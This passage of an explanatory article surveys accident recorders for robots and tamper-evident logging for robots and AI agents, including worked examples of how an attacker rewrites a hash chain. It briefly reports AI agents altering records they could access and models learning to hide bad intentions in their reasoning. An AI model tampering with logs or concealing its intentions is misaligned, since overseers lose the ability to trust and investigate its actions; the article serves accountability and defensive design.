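| actD | 001:+0090.00 | Position the software commanded for motor 1 |
| actV | 001:+0012.50 | Position motor 1 actually reached |
| irSe | 06:230 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| decC | 0003:obstacle on right | Decision number 3, with the reason |
| wifi | 1:80 | Connected, with a signal strength of 80 out of 99 |
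| chkS | 7C21E90B | Checksum, a short value calculated from the rest of the record |

The commanded and actual motor values are probably the most useful part of the record. The software commanded a turn of 90 but the motor turned only 12.5, so either something blocked the wheel or the motor failed. From the actual value alone, an investigator could not tell whether the software had commanded only a small turn. The second clock time helps match the record with other logs from the robot.

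The decision field is harder to use. Here, code 3 means "turn left", but the record does not include that definition. Each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes, and the draft does not require anyone to publish the list or store it in the recorder. The draft also sets no units, so an outside reader would have to guess that 90 means 90 degrees. Winfield and Jirotka's group did not want investigators to depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, but under this draft investigators would still need the manufacturer to decode the log.

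The draft's sample robot data record omits the robot's clock time, a required field. Its sample DD record is dated 20 April 2022 but lists a newest entry from 1 May. These mistakes do no harm in a first draft, but if the dates in a real log conflicted, an investigator would have to find out whether the clock was wrong or somebody had edited the file.

### What the draft leaves open

Sixteen of the robot data fields are optional, including those for every sensor, both motor values and the robot's decision. A recorder that stored the time every two seconds and nothing else about the robot would comply. Some freedom is necessary, because a robot without a camera cannot record images. But the standard could require a field for each sensor the robot has, and an entry when that sensor fails, as the UN's rules for car recorders do.

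The draft lacks useful fields for the robot's position, which the 2020 framework included, and for fault codes, software version and presses of the emergency stop button. The recorder would log a typed or spoken "halt" as a text command, but it would log a button press only if the manufacturer had defined an extra field for it.

Two seconds is also a long time between readings. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres in that time, so it could bump into someone and back away without either movement appearing in the log. New American rules for car recorders require readings 20 times as often.

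The draft has no trigger that locks the data after an accident. Its sample DD record describes a recorder that holds 400 records, which cover 13 minutes and 20 seconds at one record every two seconds. In the care-robot story, the robot was still wandering around when the paramedics arrived. By then, a recorder of that size would probably have overwritten its records of the fall.

The checksum only lets an investigator check whether a record has been damaged. The draft specifies a 64-bit value but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. A 32-bit checksum would still miss random damage only about once in four billion cases.

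The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because the draft calls for a non-cryptographic function. Someone who changed the reason in the sample record from "obstacle on right" to "user command" could calculate a new checksum with the same formula and replace the old one, and the altered record would pass the check. The draft defines an ethical black box as a system for "securely recording" data, but it does not cover encryption or who may read, copy or delete the records.

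### A recorder that only listens

Data may flow from the robot to the recorder but never back. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that the recorder "cannot and must not interfere" with the robot. If the robot never depends on the recorder, a broken recorder should not cause an accident. The Spirit rover, by contrast, used its stored files in normal operation, and a storage fault disabled the whole machine.

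However, the draft allows the recorder to be a program on the robot's own computer, where it could use up memory or processor time that the robot needs, even if it never sent the robot any data. Winfield's early design for the e-puck also had the recorder request data from the robot over a network, so the recorder did send messages to the robot. A separate device that only listened to messages the robot was already sending would follow the principle more strictly.

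In the draft, Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" This would break the rule that the recorder be passive, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the robot's control system would be reading from it. A phone app could avoid this by answering the user from a copy of the log. The user and the investigator would then rely on the same data, and the robot's controller would never read it.

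### A fight in a warehouse

The RoboTIPS team staged an accident in February 2024, in a room with shelves and boxes at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the performance and the inquiry that followed. The robot was a powered exoskeleton from the company Tribonix. It weighs 6.2 kilograms, straps to the arms and helps the wearer carry up to 6 kilograms. Sensors pick up electrical signals from the wearer's arm muscles, and motors at the elbows assist the movement.

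The cast had six roles:

- Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton
- Mike, his co-worker and supervisor
- a second supervisor
- a senior manager
- a paramedic
- an expert from the manufacturer, played by one of the researchers.

Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. The others knew their own roles and improvised.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box hits him in the face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face, while the manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

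Once a second, the exoskeleton sent 12 values over Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved them in a file. Six covered the muscle sensors and the signals that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque (turning force) and temperature of each elbow. An unplanned fault that day kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

Two volunteers investigated, led by Carl Macrae, a professor with expertise in accident investigation. They had not watched the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed all six characters and then studied the log.

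| Question | What the log showed | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, but no muscle data | He might not have | Low |
| Why did Paul fall? | Every value dropped to zero at the time of the fall | The exoskeleton lost power | High |

The investigators were right about the power, which the team had chosen to disconnect while Paul was not moving a box. The investigators' recommendations included a fail-safe to prevent a power failure from freezing the exoskeleton under load. A frozen exoskeleton can trap its wearer, much as a clamped factory arm can pin someone.

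They were also right to be cautious about the scuffle, and not only because the muscle data were missing. The recorder measured the elbows, but a person can shove someone with the shoulders and body while hardly bending the elbows. The readings were also a second apart, so a shove could start and finish between them.

### How to read a row of zeros

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but later say that an all-zero record could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. The later statement is more accurate. A motor's temperature cannot fall to zero in a second, so the zeros were missing readings. A broken link to the laptop might have produced the same zeros. The case for a power cut was strong because the log fitted Paul's account and the stiff arm that the paramedic found.

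After the exercise, the team recommended a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat continues while the other values are zero, the robot has power and the fault is probably in its sensors or wiring. If the heartbeat stops too, the robot may have lost power, or its connection to the recorder may have failed. To distinguish these cases, the recorder would also have to log the state of the connection.

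The investigators had trouble understanding the motor-control data and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they saw a danger in starting with the data, which can be persuasive yet incomplete.

### One performance

The study concludes that the recorder played a critical role. That is plausible for the fall, but the experiment had no second team to interview the same witnesses without seeing the log. Comparing the two teams' conclusions would have given some idea of what the recorder added. The paramedic's evidence and Paul's own account already pointed towards the exoskeleton.

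The planned fault was also an easy test, because a total power cut affects every value at once. A robot that mistakes a person for a box but otherwise works perfectly would be a much harder test, and the decision code and its reason would matter far more. The exoskeleton's recorder also does not appear to have used the draft standard's format, so the exercise tested the general idea of a recorder rather than that design.

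Macrae was not a complete outsider, because he had co-written the group's 2020 framework. He had also co-written *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), an earlier plan for a staged accident with a care robot. That plan would have kept project researchers off the investigation team. Everyone in Bristol also wanted the inquiry to succeed, and nobody withheld the log, whereas a company facing a lawsuit might have.

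Winfield and colleagues accept that they could not repeat the performance exactly, and reply that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. That is fair, but other such experiments usually involve many participants, which makes up for some of the variation. This one had a single performance and two investigators. RoboTIPS staged it as one of a series of scenarios, and running each with several teams would make the results more convincing.

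### A recorder with its own power supply

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, a group at a university near Bonn, built a different device for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), they call it a "robotic black box". It is a separate unit, with its own power supply, that monitors the data traffic between the robot's parts. The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on a memory card.

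A program called a filter handles each source of data. It ignores changes too small to matter, converts the rest to a common format and adds a timestamp if the data has none. To move the recorder to a different robot, an engineer edits a settings file and writes filters for any new kinds of connection.

After a power cut like the one in Bristol, this recorder would keep running and could show when the messages stopped. But it doesn't record small changes, so a gap in a sensor's data could mean either that the reading was steady or that the sensor had failed. The design therefore needs a heartbeat at least as much as the exoskeleton did. The group's monitoring software does check whether parts such as the laser scanners are still sending messages.

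| | Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Exoskeleton recorder | Robotic black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | Up to the designer | On a laptop | On a memory card, then on a central server |
| Power after the robot fails | Up to the designer | Yes, from the laptop | Yes, from its own supply |
| How often it records | Every 2 seconds by default, every 10 for images | Every second | As set for each source |
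| Who reads it | Not specified | The investigators, after the exercise | Technicians, over the hospital network |
| Protection against alteration | A checksum that is easy to recalculate | None described | None described |

The robotic black box is mainly a repair tool. Hospitals rarely have a robot technician on site, so Mitrevski and colleagues let remote technicians view and download its data. The robot copies its records to the server when it returns to its charging station after a job. If it were crushed or stolen on the way, the latest records would be lost unless the memory card survived.

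### Has anyone adopted it?

As of late 2026, no manufacturer, published standard or law appears to have adopted the ethical black box, although a company could be using something similar without announcing it. A British parliamentary group hosted a roundtable on the recorder in February 2022, according to Policy Connect, but no legislation seems to have followed.

The nearest published standard is IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, which rates a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people, including accident investigators. They consider the function of a flight recorder "essential" in autonomous systems. But the standard covers everything from drones to chatbots, so its requirements describe general properties rather than particular data fields.

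The closest match in European law is the AI Act's duty to log events in high-risk systems. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), this should raise the minimum that investigators can expect to find. For robots that count as machinery, though, the machinery rules have to reintroduce the duty. For international standards, a trade guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) found that none of five planned ISO safety documents for humanoid and legged robots had been published.

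In August 2026, San Mateo County in California passed a resolution to regulate commercial humanoid robots. The requirements listed in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) include permits, fire safety measures and emergency kill switches, but not a recorder. Without one, the county might be unable to find out after an accident whether anyone had pressed the robot's kill switch.

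Robot developers also want this kind of data, to help them fix their own robots. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recordings of the sensors, the robot's posture, its control variables and the state of its behaviour software, so that engineers can study failures afterwards. These recordings cover most of what Winfield and Jirotka asked for, but nothing obliges the developers to show them to anyone else.

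### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Cost is the most obvious objection, especially for cheap robots. Gregory Falco, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) that even robot lawnmowers can and should have recorders. He is probably right as far as the cost of storage goes, since a log without images needs only megabytes a day. A case that survives fire or crushing costs much more. It would make sense for a large humanoid, but ordinary flash memory could be enough for a lawnmower.

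Privacy is a more serious problem. A care robot that followed the draft could hold six days of photographs from inside someone's home, along with sound. The exoskeleton's log would show an employer how hard each worker was lifting. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* acknowledged in 2017 that researchers still had to work out what to record, how often, over what period and how to keep it private. The 2022 draft proposes what to record and how often, but it lets the size of the memory determine how long data is kept and does not deal with privacy.

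Keeping images for less time than motor and sensor readings would help. The investigators in the care-robot story used only the last 24 hours of data, so the recorder could delete older images. It could also lock the images after an accident and encrypt them, with an independent body holding the key.

Manufacturers may also worry that a detailed log would reveal how their software makes decisions. Falco and his co-authors, however, want companies to publish their recorder data so that outside analysts can find problems and other manufacturers can learn from them. Publishing everything a home robot records would be a mistake, because the data would include details of the residents' private lives. Giving the full log to investigators and publishing only their findings would protect the residents and most of the trade secrets. The investigators would still need the list of decision codes.

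That arrangement needs an investigator, but in 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident board for social robots. British workplace and care home regulators might take such a case, though the group doubted that these regulators had the expertise. Otherwise the family would have to call the manufacturer. The draft standard does require the recorder to store the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot.

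The proposals also differ on what the data are for. Winfield and Jirotka's original proposal was partly meant to establish responsibility, while the 2020 framework praises aviation for keeping safety investigations separate from blame. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents its design as a successor to the ethical black box for multi-agent AI systems, argues that one record can serve both purposes. This seems right for measurements, because a motor's position is the same whoever reads it, whereas a witness may say less if a court will hear it. But a manufacturer that fears lawsuits can still decide what its recorder measures, and the draft would let it leave out nearly everything.

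Falco and his co-authors, one of whom works for the reinsurer Swiss Re, expect insurers, courts and customers to put pressure on companies. They do not ask for a legal requirement. Insurers have an interest in knowing why a robot hurt someone, and they could charge more to cover robots without a recorder. But a higher premium paid by the operator affects the manufacturer only if buyers can choose a robot with a recorder. Winfield's proposal to ban robots without recorders would apply to every operator at once, but it would need a finished standard first.

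## Logs that reveal tampering, even by the machine that writes them

Anyone who alters a record in the ethical black box's draft format can recalculate its checksum to hide the change. Most logs have a similar weakness because the computer that writes them can usually change them too. A software fault can overwrite old entries, and an intruder with full control of the machine can edit them. Researchers have shown that such control is possible on Unitree's robots. AI agents have also altered records or settings they could access. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that analysts found evidence of log tampering in 72 percent of the cyberattacks they investigated.

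A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to it later, but does not prevent them. Computer scientists developed most of the methods for making such logs for use in servers and bank cards, but robots can use them with some adjustments.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take far too long to work out by hand. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 1.

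Suppose a warehouse robot with a speed limit of 60 centimetres per second logs its speed once a second. It hits someone just after the third entry.

| Entry | Speed (cm/s) | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 37 × 1 + 50 = 87 | 087 |
| 2 | 52 | 37 × 87 + 52 = 3,271 | 271 |
| 3 | 90 | 37 × 271 + 90 = 10,117 | 117 |
| 4 | 20 | 37 × 117 + 20 = 4,349 | 349 |
| 5 | 0 | 37 × 349 + 0 = 12,913 | 913 |

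Someone now changes the third speed from 90 to 40 to hide that the robot was going too fast. An examiner who recalculates that entry gets 37 × 271 + 40 = 10,067, so the hash should be 067, but the log has 117 and the check fails at entry 3. Entries 4 and 5 still pass, because the examiner calculates them from the stored hashes.

If the attacker also changes the third hash to 067, the failure moves to entry 4, where the examiner gets 499 instead of 349. Changing that hash moves the failure to entry 5, where the examiner gets 463 instead of 913. Once the attacker replaces 913 with 463, every check passes.

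An attacker who controls the whole log therefore only has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A stronger hash function would not help, since the attacker is using it as intended. Only someone who already had a copy of the original final hash, 913, could detect the change. For this reason, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, lets operators store the latest hash in an outside archive.

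A robot could send that copy over a very poor connection, because a SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes however long the log is. But it matters who keeps the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the archive.

### Erasing the keys

An outside copy protects only the entries written before the machine last sent a hash. To protect newer ones, Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added secret keys that keep changing. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same key, k(0). For each entry, the machine uses its current key to calculate a tag from the entry's hash, and nobody without that key can produce the right tag. The machine then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one:

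k(i+1) = H(k(i))

A good hash function works in only one direction. Anyone with k(3) can calculate k(4), but nobody can practically work back from k(4) to k(3).

Suppose an intruder takes over the warehouse robot just after it has tagged entry 3 and switched to k(4). The intruder can change the speed from 90 to 40 and recalculate the hashes, but cannot make a new tag for entry 3, because k(3) is no longer on the robot. The trusted computer can derive k(3) from k(0), so it will find that the tag is wrong. From entry 4 onwards, the intruder has the right keys and can write false entries that pass the check.

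The machine has to erase the key promptly and completely. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who breaks in after the machine writes an entry but before it erases the key can forge that entry as well. On flash memory an "erased" key could survive for years, as Tesla's deleted crash file did, so it is safer to keep the key in working memory. A power cut would then destroy the key, and the robot would have to agree on a new starting key before it could continue.

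These keys do little against a machine whose software misreports events from the beginning, because the log has no accurate earlier entries to protect. Kelsey acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

Schneier and Kelsey also proposed a shortcut for checking a log, where the trusted computer examines only the newest tag. Ma and Tsudik showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that this is unsafe. An intruder with the current key can alter an old entry, recalculate the chain and make a valid tag for the newest entry. The old tags will be wrong, but the shortcut skips them, so the trusted computer has to check every tag to detect the change.

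### Cutting off the end

If someone deletes entries 4 and 5 from the robot's log, the remaining three still have correct hashes and valid tags, and nothing in them shows that a fourth ever existed. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because an intruder most wants to remove the last entries before the break-in.

The intruder can't add a new entry 4 to the shortened log because the key for it is gone, so the log has to end there. That would look suspicious on an office server, but on a wrecked robot it would look like a power cut. The Jeju Air recorders, for example, stopped four minutes early without anyone tampering with them.

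In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing entry when it finishes a log properly. This helps with logs that end normally, but most logs that end in an accident will lack a closing entry even if nobody has tampered with them.

Ma and Tsudik solve this by folding all the tags into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. To cut off the last two entries, the intruder would need the running tag from two entries earlier, which the machine no longer has. An old backup containing that tag would undo this protection. The design also makes accident investigation harder, because one damaged entry makes the check fail for the whole log. A crash may well damage a robot's memory, so keeping individual tags too would be useful.

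Ma and Tsudik object that individual hashes and tags add at least 64 bytes to each entry, which is a lot for a medical implant. A robot that logs ten entries a second would need about 55 megabytes a day for these hashes and tags, which is very little compared with its camera images.

A simpler remedy is for the robot to send its latest hash and entry count to an outside receiver at regular intervals. If it does this every ten seconds, nobody can remove more than about the last ten seconds of entries unnoticed. The receiver could be another robot. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange their latest hashes and write them into each other's logs. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), smart devices keep receipts for one another's logs, and a trusted third party has to store only a little data. An attacker would then have to alter several robots' logs to rewrite the history of one.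 The protection is weaker if one company owns the whole fleet, or if an intrusion can spread from robot to robot.

### A recorder that only accepts additions

Tamper-evident logs can reveal that an entry is missing, but they can't bring it back. Preventing deletion takes hardware, and Schneier and Kelsey suggested a write-once disc or a paper printout. HARDLOG, which Ahmad and colleagues designed for office computers and servers, is a small separate computer with its own storage. The main computer can add entries to it over a USB cable but can't change or delete old ones. An administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete entries remotely.

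The main difficulty is speed, because a busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, and sending each one separately would slow it down badly. Some systems therefore collect entries for several seconds before storing them safely, but an attacker may need only a few hundred milliseconds to delete them.

Before a risky operation, such as starting a new program or changing a user's permissions, HARDLOG makes the computer wait until the recorder has received every entry so far. Entries for routine operations, such as opening a file, reach the recorder within 15 milliseconds. HARDLOG slowed the computer by 6.3 percent on average across the programs that Ahmad and colleagues tested, compared with 9.5 percent for the standard Linux logging system. However, a simple attack can tamper with a log in about 5 milliseconds, so the latest routine entries may still be at risk.

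The prototype's parts cost $120. Its designers call for backup power so that the recorder can finish writing if someone cuts the main supply. About a second is enough, and a capacitor can provide it, as in a car's EDR.

A robot would need a different policy from HARDLOG's for full storage. When HARDLOG runs out of space, it stops accepting new entries, and the main computer pauses any program that would generate one. This is a nuisance on a laptop, but pausing the program that controls a moving robot could cause an accident. Winfield's rule that a recorder must never interfere with the robot is safer, but under that rule the robot will sometimes act before its latest entries are secure.

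Refusing new entries also keeps the wrong ones for an accident investigator. Ahmad and colleagues want to keep the entries from before a break-in and consider later ones worthless. After an accident, the newest entries are usually the most useful, so a ring buffer that locks when the robot hits something would work better.

HARDLOG does not protect against someone with physical access, and the administrator can always delete entries. In a fleet of delivery robots, the administrator would probably work for the company that might be liable. The prototype has no obvious successor on the market, and its public code (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, *Hardlog*, 2022) has been read-only since August 2025.

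### Checking which software wrote the log

Ahmad and colleagues assume that the main computer ran trustworthy software until someone broke in. Hardware attestation lets an outsider test part of that assumption.

It relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip hashes this together with the value already in one of its registers and stores the result there, so the register ends up holding the last hash in a chain that covers everything the computer loaded. Software can add to the chain but cannot reset it without restarting the machine.

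The check then has three steps:

1. The outsider sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip returns its register values and the random number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The outsider checks the signature and the number, then compares the register values with those expected for the approved software.

If an intruder installs altered software before the machine starts, the register values will differ, even if the machine still displays the old version number. The random number prevents the intruder from replaying an answer recorded before the change.

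Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes tying this answer to a particular log entry by including the entry's hash in what the chip signs. He tried four cases on a software imitation of a TPM:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved software and a fresh random number | Accepted |
| A changed value for the AI model | Mismatch reported |
| An old answer replayed | Rejected as out of date |
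| A false log entry presented with a genuine answer | Rejected |

Sokolov describes this as a demonstration of feasibility, and the changed "model" was only a stand-in value. The results show that the procedure works, but not how well a real chip would withstand an attack.

Attestation also shows only which software started, not whether that software works properly. Cruise's robotaxi would have passed attestation while running the program that mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. An intruder who takes over a program after startup may leave the register values unchanged. A check after an accident shows only what the robot is running now, so the robot has to save an attestation every time it starts, and someone has to keep the expected values for old software versions.

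A processor can offer further protection with a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. It is designed to keep the code inside unaltered and the data confidential. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this as a guarantee, which is a little strong, since attackers may steal the keys or extract information indirectly.

When a robot depends on an AI model on someone else's server, the provider can update the model without telling anyone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists proving a model's version as an unsolved problem. The log should at least include each request, the answer and the version number the provider gave.

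### The Agent Flight Recorder

Software agents carry out tasks using tools such as files, email and databases, and their records raise the same questions as a robot's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for such agents that combines several of these defences.

Each entry records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the system checked, whether a person approved the action, what actually ran, what changed as a result, what information the agent had used, what code it was running, and which other agent, if any, had requested the action. Recording the proposed action separately from what ran is as useful as recording a robot's commanded movement separately from its actual movement.

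The recorder leaves out the AI model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between models and versions, may contain private information or trade secrets, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want investigators to have the reasoning because it can show how an agent misunderstood a task or came to follow a malicious instruction. They also cite evidence that models can learn to hide bad intentions in their reasoning if training penalises them for expressing those intentions. The reasoning is worth keeping as a clue, encrypted and for a limited time, but investigators should not assume it is a truthful account of the model's intentions.

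The entries form a hash chain, which the recorder divides into batches of 100. It hashes each entry in a batch, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch, the operator needs to show only that entry and about seven hashes, so the other 99 entries stay private. The recorder combines each root with the previous one and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a very hard-to-rewrite database maintained by many independent computers.

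For the main tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 actions. For each type of change, they tampered with a log at ten positions.

| Change to the log | Detected with a hash chain | With batches added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
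| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed only changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to expose them.

The 90 and 100 percent figures are less reassuring than they look, because the simulated attacker evidently did not recalculate the rest of the chain. An attacker who did, as in the warehouse example, would always escape detection by the hash chain, and probably by the batches too if the recorder kept the roots only on the same computer. Protection against a complete rewrite therefore depends on publishing the roots.

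The recorder is fast, adding about 27 microseconds per entry. The paper gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time to record an entry, and plain logging took about 20. An entry takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1 percent of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction, which a robot would have to do in the background. A smaller test with 38 actions from real runs of a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

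Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 entries costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, publishing the log of a robot that records one entry a second around the clock would cost about $720 a year. Publishing in batches of 1,000 entries would cut this to about $70, but would leave up to 17 minutes of entries without outside protection.

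Most robots probably do not need a blockchain. It is useful when two parties in a dispute have never agreed on a neutral record keeper. If the parties have agreed on one, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler, though they did not test one. A safety regulator could name such a service in advance for every robot of a certain type.

They state six limits:

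- An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.
- Entries written after a break-in may be false.
- If someone loses the full entries, the published roots cannot restore them.
- The recorder does not capture the model's internal workings or messages that agents exchange by other routes.
- While the blockchain is unavailable, the unprotected period grows.
- An operator can deliberately delay publication.

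Deliberate delay is especially worrying after an accident, because the company could rewrite the current batch before its recorder publishes the next root, then publish a root that matches the altered batch. So someone outside the company has to watch for late roots.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects false entries just as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the program that runs an AI agent's tools and records what happened. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

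Omissions can also be unintentional. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, a widely used coding harness produced records that looked complete but left out actions the model had requested. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Careful reading is a weak defence against tampering. When Dai and colleagues made a single change to each of a set of records, a panel of human readers noticed 37 percent of the changes and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the unaltered records. One AI model detected 85 percent of the changes but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered records.

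Dai and colleagues got much better results by having a second writer keep a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, then comparing it with the harness's record. In one set of tests, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Comparing a signed log with a second record can reveal a discrepancy but may not explain it. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed, passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server's record lists four. Either the log is incomplete or someone else used the agent's account, and the two records can't show which.

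Zhao also points out that such a claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose a manufacturer says its robot has stopped every time someone pressed the emergency stop. One press without a stop disproves this, provided there is reliable evidence of the press. Confirming it takes an independent record of every press. A separate safety controller with its own memory, wired to the button, could supply that record, and a second recorder could log the current going to the motors.

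Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. International and European standards on AI logging could add detail, but neither was final in September 2026.

### False data and lost keys

A second writer helps little if both writers rely on the same faulty sensor. Many robots run on ROS 2, a set of robot software with security features that can encrypt messages and confirm who sent them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that these features do not show whether a message matches the robot's physical state. If someone tapes over a distance sensor, the robot will sign and store readings of the tape instead of its surroundings.

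A second type of sensor can help investigators spot a faulty reading. If the camera shows a clear corridor while the distance sensor reports a wall, one of them is wrong. But if the robot never made a measurement, hashes, keys and security chips cannot recover it.

Encryption can make data the robot recorded unreadable. If the only decryption key is lost, nobody can read the entry, although the hash still shows that it existed and that nobody has changed it. This could happen if a small manufacturer goes out of business or an owner throws away an old phone. A spare key prevents this, but a thief could steal it too.

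### Permanent records and privacy

Tamper-evident logs are meant to last, while privacy law often requires companies to delete personal data. A care robot's log could include photographs of someone's bedroom, and removing them from an ordinary hash chain would look like tampering.

One way to delete private content is to encrypt it, build the chain from hashes, and later destroy the key. The content becomes unreadable, but the chain still passes its checks. *aiAuthZ* does something similar. After a set period, it clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry to record the redaction. Anyone can still see that an event took place and when the operator removed the details.

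A hash can sometimes reveal the content it was computed from. If an entry contains only the name of one of 200 warehouse workers, anyone with the staff list can hash all 200 names and find the match. The recorder should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the key.

Destroying a key to erase data can also fail if someone can recalculate the key. The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying an entry's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it, so they recommend destroying the batch key. But anyone with the master secret can recalculate the batch key too. The data therefore remain recoverable unless the operator destroys the master secret, which would also end access to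 every other entry. Giving each day's data its own random key would avoid this.

It is not settled whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining information can still identify someone.

A company could also use key destruction to get rid of evidence, by destroying the keys the day after an accident and saying it was protecting its customers' privacy. An accident should therefore automatically suspend deletion of the records from the hours around it, much as an airbag deployment locks an EDR record. The rest of the log could still expire on schedule.

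### Who should hold the keys

A log can have one key for protecting entries against changes and another for reading them, and the two call for different holders.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, anyone with the starting key can both check and forge the tags. A manufacturer that ran the trusted computer could therefore rewrite a robot's whole history with valid tags. Digital signatures avoid this, because one key signs the entries and a different, public key checks them. Ma and Tsudik describe a version of their scheme that works this way. Ideally, the recorder creates the signing key inside its own chip and never releases it. In HARDLOG, however, the administrator creates the device's keys and could keep a copy.

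For reading the log, there is a reasonable case for each of the possible holders:

| Key holder | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Can interpret the data and fix a fault in every robot of that model | May be liable, and may go out of business |
| Owner | Can protect private data from a home or workplace | May be liable, and may lose the key |
| Authority | Usually has no stake in who is to blame | One leak could expose data from thousands of robots, and few countries have an accident investigator for robots |
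| Several jointly | Nobody can read the log alone, and losing one share does no harm | Takes longer, and holders who may be liable can refuse together |

Sokolov compares a hardware-backed record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which people trust because someone other than the crew seals and opens it. A robot's manufacturer would normally seal the robot's record, but the manufacturer may be the one under investigation. That is a good reason not to give it the only key to read the record.

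Joint custody relies on secret sharing, which Schneier and Kelsey suggest for protecting a log's starting key. In a simple version, the secret is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 42 and the line is y = 42 + 5x. The manufacturer receives the point (1, 47), the owner (2, 52) and the authority (3, 57). Any two of them can draw the line and find 42. One point doesn't determine the secret, because a line through it can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing.

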